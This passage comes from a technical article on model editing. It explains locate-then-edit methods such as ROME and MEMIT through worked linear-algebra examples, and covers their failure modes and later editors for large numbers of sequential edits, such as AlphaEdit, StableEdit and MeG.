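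Datta and colleagues also found a quicker way to pick the layer. A gradient lists how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a given answer. For each layer, they multiply the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one, weight by weight, and add up the products over a sample of facts. They then edit the layer with the highest total. This method ran at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, and on GPT-2 XL it usually chose slightly better layers than causal tracing did. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so traces averaged over many facts seem to be of some use.

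Location may matter even less for broad habits. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca by editing its attention heads, which run side by side within each attention layer. They used a simple classifier to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had little effect. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

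Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones with this method, so the chosen heads had an advantage only when the edit was crude. Both sets came close to the results of training all the heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well alone, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier's results.

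### Erasing is a harder test

An edit can make a model give a new answer without removing the old one, which is not enough for someone who wants to delete a phone number. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests editing the layers that look up a fact rather than the later ones that extract the answer. If only the later layers are edited, the fact stays in the residual stream, and an attacker may find another way to get it out.

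It is hard to check whether an edit changed the right weights when nobody knows which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training facts into known weights, using models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided invented people's personal details into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights they could use. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights.

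Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from revealing the details, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple training method the true location, it erased the details and resisted such attacks well.

This is the best evidence so far that location matters. It is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that traces don't help with erasing, because their study measured only whether the model still gave the answer, and a trace may not identify the right weights. However, scattering a fact over a random 5% of the weights is artificial, and ordinary training may not leave facts in places that can be separated so cleanly.

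### Choosing a layer, a neuron or a direction

The best evidence for choosing a layer comes from making the same kind of edit at each layer on a sample of similar facts and scoring reliability, generality and locality. The best-scoring layer can then be used for new facts. Gradients or averaged traces can shorten the list of layers to try. The control is the same edit, with the same settings, at a few randomly chosen layers. This comparison is worth making because the benefit of choosing a layer can vary between models. On one test set, Datta and colleagues' chosen layer beat random layers by 13 points on GPT-2 XL (98.5% to 85.4%), but by only half a point on Llama 2 7B.

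Choosing a neuron to edit requires stronger evidence, because superposition means that it probably serves several features. Switching it off should weaken the model's recall of the target fact across many wordings and leave similar facts unchanged. Dai and colleagues used random neurons as their control, which is a weak comparison because most neurons have little to do with any given answer. A stricter control would use equally active neurons in the same layer, or neurons selected for another fact of the same kind, such as the capital of France.

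A direction is only a candidate if the evidence for it is that a classifier can read a concept from it. Moving activations along the direction should also change the model's behaviour, and by more than an equally large move in a random direction at the same layer. If the edit is refined by training, an edit at the control location needs the same training, or the comparison will repeat the mistake that Wang and Veitch exposed. Candidates from newer methods, such as splitting the weights into parameter subcomponents or having a language model inspect them, need the same checks.

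If the control edit works equally well, the original edit may still be usable, but its success isn't evidence that the fact or habit was stored in the edited location. For erasure, the comparison should also include attempts to recover the deleted information, since two edits can suppress an answer equally well even when only one removes the underlying information.

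## Writing one new fact into a layer

Once someone has chosen a layer, the edit becomes a linear algebra problem: change one weight matrix so that one input gives a new output while other inputs give nearly the same outputs as before. ROME, the locate-then-edit method from 2022, solves this with a formula and takes about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL. The formula comes from earlier work on image generators and relies on a much older idea about how a matrix can store information.

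### A matrix as a memory

A weight matrix W can act as an associative memory. The input vector is a key k, the output vector is the value v stored under that key, and multiplying W by k retrieves v (Wk = v). Bau credits Teuvo Kohonen and James A. Anderson with describing this independently in the 1970s.

Storing is just as simple if the keys have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. To store (5, 2) under the key (1, 0) and (3, 7) under the key (0, 1), write the two values as the columns of W:

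W = 5 3
  2 7

Multiplying W by the key (1, 0) gives its first column, and multiplying it by the key (0, 1) gives its second, with no interference between the two.

A matrix with n columns can hold only n such pairs, because an n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to each other. With more pairs, the keys overlap and recall becomes approximate. The best matrix W then minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs, ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values.

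Keys and values are an interpretation of a trained network. Nobody stored any pairs in it, and training may not have produced the best possible memory for any particular set of pairs. We can test the interpretation by checking whether edits based on it work.

### Hats on horses

Bau's group first tried this in 2020 on GANs, the image generators described earlier. In one typical layer, a key is a list of 512 numbers describing one location in the image, and its value is a small patch of features that later layers turn into shapes. The group found that one key tends to match similar places in many images, so changing the value stored under it should change all those places.

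Their interface has three steps, called copy, paste and context. To put hats on horses, a user brushes over a rider's helmet in one generated image and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The helmet's features become the new value, and the features at the horse's head become the key. The user then marks the heads of a few more horses to specify the kind of place where the new rule applies. About eight seconds later, the generator draws hats on horses of various sizes and poses. The original model never drew a horse in a hat, and there were none in its training photos.

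The program finds a matrix that returns the new value for the chosen key while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. Under these conditions, the weights can change only along one direction, which depends on the chosen key and the statistics of all the keys. The new value determines only how far the weights move in that direction. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, so the program finds the distance by gradual adjustment.

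Restricting the direction made one edit more effective and reduced unwanted changes. The edit, which replaced the domes on generated churches with spires, was allowed ten directions instead of one. It turned 92% of dome pixels into spire and scored 0.02 for unwanted change elsewhere in the image (lower is better). Adjusting the same layer with no limit on direction converted 81% and scored 0.29. Fine-tuning all the weights converted 41% and scored 0.36.

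An edit to make faces smile was less impressive. It raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, slightly less than fine-tuning did, but it again changed the rest of the image far less.

The method could also delete things. A church generator had learned to add the watermarks found on stock photos, and 90 were visible in a sample of 1,000 images. Switching off the 30 units most linked to the watermarks left six, while a single-direction edit removed them all. In a kitchen generator, adding windows normally brightened the reflections on tables, and another single-direction edit reversed this rule. However, MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* reported that some rules appeared to be edit-proof.

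### Turning a fact into a key and a value

Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, treating the second matrix of an MLP layer as the memory. The key is the list of neuron activations entering this matrix, and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. To edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", ROME needs a key k∗ that stands for the Eiffel Tower and a value v∗ that makes the model answer "Rome".

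To compute the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name and records the neuron activations at the name's last token, the position that causal tracing had picked out. Those activations also depend on the words before the name, so ROME puts various short random texts in front of it and averages the results. Without this averaging, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

No existing value encodes "in Rome" in the right form, so the program has to search for one. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector and lets the later layers run as usual. It then adjusts the vector, but not the model's weights, for at most 20 steps to make "Rome" more probable. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

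### The formula

The remaining problem is to find a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′k∗ = v∗ and has the smallest possible error on the keys already stored. ROME assumes that the old matrix W was already the best memory for those keys. The standard condition for this, with ᵀ meaning that rows and columns swap places, is

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Adding the requirement W′k∗ = v∗ contributes one extra term, by the usual method for minimizing under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers):

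W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ

Here L is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V altogether. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the update:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k∗ = v∗ then determines L:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the value the matrix currently gives. The weights change only along the direction C⁻¹k∗. C records how much the stored keys use each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from heavily used directions. The same formula also minimizes the total change in the outputs for the stored keys, ‖W′K − WK‖², and that version of the problem doesn't require W to have stored the original associations perfectly.

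Because V has dropped out, the edit doesn't require a list of the facts in the model. Meng and colleagues estimated C once per model from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They used every token in the articles, so C describes ordinary text rather than facts in particular.

The update multiplies a column by a row, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. This is called a rank-one matrix, which is why the method is named ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. Despite this simple form, an edit to GPT-2 XL generally makes small changes to nearly all of the edited matrix's roughly ten million weights.

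The formula is not specific to transformers, either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different design.

### A worked example

Let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as it would if the memory held four copies of the key (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1). The new fact has the key k∗ = (1, 1) and the value v∗ = (1, 3).

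1. At present Wk∗ = (1, 1), so the gap is v∗ − Wk∗ = (0, 2).
2. Dividing each part of k∗ by the matching entry of C gives C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1).
3. The bottom of the fraction is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
4. So L = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
5. Multiplying L by the row (0.25, 1) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). Adding it to W gives W′, with rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

W′ returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), as required. For the common key (1, 0) it now returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), and for the rare key (0, 1) it returns (0, 2.6) instead of (0, 1).

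An update that ignores C, treating both directions as equally common, would give a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). It stores the new fact equally well but spreads the damage differently:

| | Using C | Ignoring C |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the new key (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Disturbance to the common key (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Disturbance to the rare key (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Squared error, counting the common key four times | 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2 | 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 |

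ROME therefore changes the layer's outputs less for common keys than for rare ones. This lowers the total damage, but a rare key may belong to a fact that somebody cares about.

For any key k, the edit adds to the output the gap (0, 2) times k's overlap with the new key k∗. The overlap is (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk divided by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, which equals 1 for k∗ itself, 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one.

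### ROME's scores in 2022

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. It counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if some third answer is more probable than both. For similar subjects, the old answer has to stay ahead. These were the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately to a fresh copy of the model:

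| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Every other method in the table either damaged similar subjects or failed on many rewordings, but ROME mostly avoided both problems. On GPT-J it scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%.

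Results were more mixed when the edited models wrote longer texts. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician". It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. But when ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from the limited fine-tuning in the table. They more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

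These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models that are small by today's standards, and ROME did far worse on the later tests of an edit's consequences. Its other faults show up even in tests that cover only the edited fact.

### The edit depends on the subject's name

ROME stores the new value under a key taken from one particular name, and *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the edit can fail when the prompt uses another. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French, the model wrote about French whenever the prompt contained "Jeff Bezos", but answered "Spanish" for "the founder of Amazon". Another edit changed what "cheese" is made from. It didn't affect the model's answers for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it did change them for some individual cheeses, such as cheddar.

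This is roughly what the overlap rule predicts if "cheese" and "cheddar" produce similar keys and "fromage" produces a different one, although the post doesn't measure the keys. It covers only a few examples, mostly on GPT-2, and its author found that results varied with the prompt's wording. Larger tests now exist. *UniEdit* (2025) includes questions that use another name for the edited subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wikipedia's redirects to ask about the same fact under several names, such as "NYT" and "The New York Times", though its questions aren't specifically for edited models.

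ROME also requires the position where the subject's name ends, because it takes its key from the last token of that name. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that taking the key from the last token of the question instead reduced accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% on the edited question and from 68.4% to 23.6% on rewordings. ROME is therefore hard to use on a paragraph that has no single subject.

### Facts that work in one direction

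A single edit changes a fact in only one direction. In the LessWrong post, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome named the Colosseum when asked for the famous tower in Rome. When asked for the famous tower in Paris, it once replied, "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured how serious the problem is in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and later added newer models. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England, so the edited model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. They kept only cases where the unedited model did not already give the answer expected after the edit, so every model scored zero before editing.

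| Model edited with ROME | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.0% | 3.6% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.1% | 0.3% | 35.7% |

The yes-or-no scores look better, but they would also rise if the edit only made the model more likely to say "yes". For most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, the edit didn't make the correct reverse answer more probable. When they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt with some examples, the model answered 51.8% of the reverse questions correctly, so it can often reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

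In the memory picture, a question about England's capital produces a key for England, but ROME changed the value stored under the key for Paris. The edit therefore has no effect on the question unless the two keys overlap. One remedy is to store the fact twice. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in missing words in any order rather than from left to right. Even in these models, an edit fitted to one key may not change the answer to the reverse question, so the method builds keys from both ends of the sentence.

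Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, argue that the editing formula is only part of the problem. They trained language models on a dataset of related facts, and some of the models learned to represent relations in a bilinear form. Only in those models did an edit to one fact carry over correctly to its reverse and to other facts that followed from it. If this also holds for models trained on ordinary text, the same edit could succeed in one model and fail in another because they had learned the relation differently.

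### Single edits that disable a model

In early 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit could ruin a model, even when it was the first edit made to it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls such edits "disabling edits". They changed the weights about a thousand times more than other edits did.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, tried ROME on all of CounterFact and found 77 such edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. That is fewer than one in 250, so the damage hardly shows in an average score. In the worst case for GPT-J, accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero. Locality scores didn't reliably catch the problem either. One ruined copy of GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score because the score covered only a few short questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues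 recommend instead checking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

In most of the disabling edits to the two GPT models, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the failures to a mistake in ROME's code. The formula uses k∗ in several places, and k∗ should always be the key averaged over random opening texts. In some places, the code instead used the key for the prompt with nothing in front of it.

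The two keys are usually similar, so the mistake usually does little harm. But the first token in a GPT model has no earlier tokens before it, and its activations are very different from those of later tokens. When the edit involves the first token, the denominator in L can come close to zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 for edits that disabled the model and 9.60 for normal edits.

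The worked example shows how dividing by such a small number can make the memory useless even when the edit succeeds. Suppose the averaged key is still (1, 1), but the subject on its own gives the key (1, −0.24). The faulty formula divides by 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01 instead of 1.25, and the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (81, 325). It returns exactly the requested value, (1, 3), for the subject on its own, but for the common key (1, 0) it returns (1, 81) instead of (1, 0).

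Using the averaged key everywhere fixes this. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the version by Gupta and colleagues raised the score on rewordings from 96.3% to 99.1% and on similar subjects from 75.8% to 80.6%, with almost no loss on the edited prompts. In the cases that had ruined GPT-2 XL, the same correction lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69.

The corrected formula still fails on most of these difficult facts, but the failures no longer damage the model. In GPT-2 XL, only 5% of the edits took effect, because the corrected formula stores the fact under the averaged key, while a prompt that starts with the subject produces a different key. Putting random text in front of the prompt raised this to 100%, but only 17% of rewordings worked. The problem is mostly absent in newer models such as Llama 3, because their software puts a special token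 at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, those models collapsed too.

Llama 2 also adds this token, and its 21 disabling edits follow a different pattern in which the subjects end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." The correction also prevents these collapses, but Yang and colleagues could not explain what is special about such names.

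## Making thousands of edits to the same model

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its high scores from 2022 were measured on models with a single edit. Anyone maintaining a real model might have thousands of facts to correct over time. Batch editing changes the weights for a whole set of facts in one calculation, while sequential editing applies each change to the weights produced by the previous one. Many experiments combine the two, for instance by making 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100. A batch method can balance all the new facts against one another, but a sequential method also has to preserve earlier edits.

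### Solving for many facts together

MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to batches of edits. Like ROME, it treats an MLP matrix as a memory, but it does not require the matrix to return each new value exactly. It minimizes the total squared error over the old and new key-value pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, in which ROME makes storing the new fact a strict requirement and MEMIT balances it against preserving the old ones.

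Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and the columns of R the gaps between the values wanted for them and the values W gives now. C again describes the old keys. Subtracting the least-squares condition for the old pairs from the condition for all the pairs gives

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The earlier worked example shows the compromise. W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the new key (1, 1) should return (1, 3). MEMIT's formula gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.22, 1.89), which returns (1, 2.11), short of the target. But it changes the old outputs less than ROME does. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by 0.22 instead of 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 0.89 instead of 1.6. In a real model, a multiplier on C sets how much weight the old associations get.

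MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, the program searches for a vector that produces the new answer when it replaces the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token.
2. It changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target.
3. It runs the model again, since the change affects every later layer, and has layer 4 supply a fifth of the remaining gap. Layer 5 supplies a quarter of what is then left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

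Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Guessing would score about 50% on CounterFact. ROME's performance had begun to degrade by 32 edits. MEND barely changed the model, and fine-tuning left it unable to write coherent text. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours.

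### Why long sequences fail

In early 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reported the effects of making edits one at a time. ROME's edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL almost always succeeded at first, but each one slightly damaged other facts, including earlier edits. After between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly forgot most of its earlier edits and could no longer do simple language tasks. With MEMIT, also applied one edit at a time, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many facts as with ROME.

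The mistake in ROME's code probably explains some of its sudden failures, but MEMIT's breakdown doesn't seem to come from a single bad edit. When the researchers applied the edit that had broken the model to a fresh copy, the copy didn't break. The distance between the edited weights and the original ones grew steadily as edits accumulated, then jumped when the model broke down. According to the paper, the later layers learned to work with the edited layer's original output and can't use its output once the layer has drifted too far.

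Edits also interfere with one another directly when their keys overlap. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this interference for the segments of a long text, each stored under its own key. Even small shifts in a stored value can add up over many edits. If each of 1,000 later edits moves an earlier value by 0.01, the total shift is about 0.3 when the directions are random, because the shifts mostly cancel, but 10 when they all point the same way.

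The overlap is greatest when two edits concern the same subject. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject's name, so edits to LeBron James's citizenship and to the team he plays for have nearly the same key. A matrix can return only one value for one key, and the search for the second value includes no requirement to preserve the first fact.

CounterFact rarely tests multiple edits to the same subject, because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They tried six editing methods on three models and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and the closely related PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods were less effective overall, but sharing a subject hardly affected them.

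Duan and colleagues then found that the first edit in a sequence survived much less well when the last edit had the same subject. In these cases, the two edits' keys pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. In an earlier trial with MEMIT, locality and perplexity barely changed as more edits shared a subject, so the usual checks for damage would miss the problem. Making the edits in a batch doesn't avoid it either, since the keys are just as similar.

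### Editing only in unused directions

MEMIT limits the damage to old keys but doesn't rule it out. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead allows only changes that leave the matrix's output the same for a chosen set of preserved keys. If Δ is the change to the matrix, Δk must be zero for every preserved key k.

Let W be the identity matrix again, with the new key (1, 1), the target (1, 3) and one preserved key, (1, 0). Multiplying Δ by (1, 0) gives its first column, which must be zero to preserve that key's output. Multiplying Δ by (1, 1) then gives its second column, which must equal the gap (0, 2). The only possible Δ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The edited matrix returns (1, 3) for the new key and still returns exactly (1, 0) for the preserved one. For the unprotected key (0, 1), it now returns (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), a larger disturbance than ROME or MEMIT caused.

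If (0, 1) is preserved too, the edit becomes impossible. The new key is the sum of the two preserved keys, so Δ(1, 1) = Δ(1, 0) + Δ(0, 1) = 0, and the output stays at (1, 1) whatever the target is. The same applies to any new key in the span of the preserved keys, meaning any weighted sum of them. A key just outside the span can be edited, but may need a much larger weight change. With only (1, 0) preserved, producing the gap (0, 2) takes a weight change of 200 for the key (1, 0.01), compared with 2 for (1, 1).

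Fang and colleagues collect the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but a key in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 numbers. Together, that many keys probably use every direction at least a little, so exact protection would leave no room for edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of KKᵀ below 0.01, where K holds the preserved keys), which makes the protection approximate from the start.

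If P is the matrix that removes the used directions and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, the full update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The term with Kₚ penalizes changes to earlier edits but doesn't prevent them. The identity matrix I penalizes large changes, so the edit for a new fact may not fully reach its target.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edited prompts and 94.2% on rewordings, while MEMIT scored 65.7% and 64.7%. On GPT-J, the two methods scored nearly the same on both measures. Llama 3 8B's score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after AlphaEdit's edits, so protecting the sampled keys did not stop the edits from affecting many neighbouring facts.

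Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, confirmed these scores and then kept editing. The table gives the share of edited prompts that favoured the new answer:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

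All four models performed at the level of guessing by 5,000 edits. The free directions may have filled up, but in that case GPT-J shouldn't have recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The damage to Llama 3 8B looks more certain, because its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

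At 2,000 edits, the study also found that edited models with near-perfect scores wrote incoherent text, though the cause may be a fault in the released software. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because Gemma rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Learned editors and running averages

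A learned editor replaces the formula with a second network. MEND computes the gradient that fine-tuning would use to teach the new fact, then small networks trained on example edits convert that gradient into a rank-one weight change. MEND took 98 seconds to make 10,000 edits, while MEMIT took hours, but in Meng and colleagues' test MEND's performance was already declining at six edits. One likely reason is that its networks are trained on the gradients of an unedited model, and those gradients change as edits alter the weights. A later editor, MALMEN, combines the proposed changes for many facts by least squares, much as MEMIT does.

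Two editors from 2025, RLEdit and UltraEdit, keep working through far more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a shared step they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the program records the key and the gradient at the layer's output. From each number in these, it subtracts that number's average over all edits so far, then divides by its standard deviation. If one number in the gradient has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 13 becomes 1.5. The program then uses least squares, with a penalty on large changes, to compute a weight update from the results.

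Subtracting the average removes whatever all the edits have in common, which would otherwise add up over a long sequence. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the gradients drift more and more slowly, the updates then stay limited in size and those for unrelated edits tend towards right angles to each other. They can't check that condition directly, but their running estimates behaved as they would if it held.

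The StableEdit paper also reports that earlier edits can help later ones. An editor did better on the second half of a sequence if it had also made the first half, presumably because it had better averages by then. StableEdit therefore makes some practice edits first. It also corrects for correlations between numbers in the gradient.

This is the share of edited questions answered correctly after 20,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, in batches of 100:

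| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8% | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 85.3% | 78.0% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 87.4% | 82.1% |

MEMIT's result shows how much harder sequential editing is. In 2022 it scored 96.7% on GPT-J with 10,000 ZsRE edits in a single batch.

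After StableEdit made 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from a larger dataset, WikiBigEdit, the model still answered 72.4% of the edited questions and 66.9% of their rewordings correctly. That many edits take about 14 hours at StableEdit's 0.1 seconds each, but would take five weeks at AlphaEdit's six seconds each.

The evidence that normalization prevents collapse is unclear. When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit on Mistral 7B, the score on edited questions fell from 78.9% to 39.1%. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores matched too, so the edits had become too weak to have any effect. Some of normalization's benefit may therefore come from giving each edit a sensible size.

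The locality scores are also easy to misread, because they measure accuracy on unrelated questions rather than whether the answers stayed the same. On Llama 3 8B, this accuracy rose from 38.9% to 53.8% over the 500,000 edits, so the edits must have changed many unrelated answers, even if mostly for the better. Questions that take several steps also remain hard. After 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, StableEdit scored 37.2% on them, compared with 78.9% on the edited questions.

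### Keeping edits outside the weights

Other methods avoid drift by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a memory. SERAC (2022) stores the edits in a list. A classifier checks whether a question falls under one of them, and if so, a smaller model answers it. GRACE (2023) saves the activations that each edited prompt produces at one layer, along with a replacement output. It uses the replacement when later activations are close enough to the saved ones. WISE (2024) copies part of one layer, edits the copy, and uses the activations to choose between the copy and the original.

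As long as the memory stays off for unrelated questions, the model answers them exactly as before, however many edits there are. The hard part is therefore the gate, which decides when to use the memory. GRACE's gate, for example, misses rewordings if its distance limit is too small and applies edits to unrelated questions if the limit is too large. Edits can also interfere with each other in WISE's copied weights, so WISE spreads them over different subsets of those weights and merges them afterwards.

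The storage and computation that an editing method needs can also grow with the number of edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) tested SCEN, which stores extra neurons for its edits, but stopped at 2,048 edits because the method needed too much computation and memory.

MeG is both a learned editor and an attached memory. It adds a single neuron to the model and generates new weights for that neuron with each question. Setup starts by fitting a separate neuron for each fact, so that adding it makes the model give the new answer. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then learns to produce the right neuron from the text of the question.

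MeG's gate is a small network trained to sort the edited questions into ten groups that Wan and colleagues assigned at random. After training, it classifies those questions and their rewordings with high confidence, and other questions with low confidence. When confidence is low, the program sets the extra neuron to zero.

Wan and colleagues made 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch and had the model write out its own answers. Their locality score requires unchanged answers, not just correct ones:

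| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| MALMEN | 87.2% | 58.0% | 44.7% |
| MeG | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

MeG's main advantage is locality, and much of that comes from the gate. On the smaller model Phi-2, locality after 10,000 edits was 91.1% with the gate and 48.9% without it. MeG's weak point is rewordings. Its generality on Llama 3 8B fell from 81.4% at 1,024 edits to 61.3% at 10,000. Generating the neuron adds about 0.03 seconds per question on Phi-2, or 6% of the total time. But the diffusion model learns from the whole set of edits at once, so adding facts later would probably require retraining it.

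A gate that detects rewordings may also miss questions about an edit's consequences. "Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city?" isn't worded much like "The Eiffel Tower is in", and if the gate stays closed, the model will use its original weights and still answer "Seine".

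## Changing a concept or a habit instead of a fact

Each fact edit described so far attaches a new answer to one subject or question. A habit such as giving long replies affects answers on every subject, so there is no single key to edit. Researchers instead look for a direction in activation space along which the habit varies, and push the activations either way along it. They can do this while the model runs, or build the change into the weights.

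### Finding a direction by subtraction

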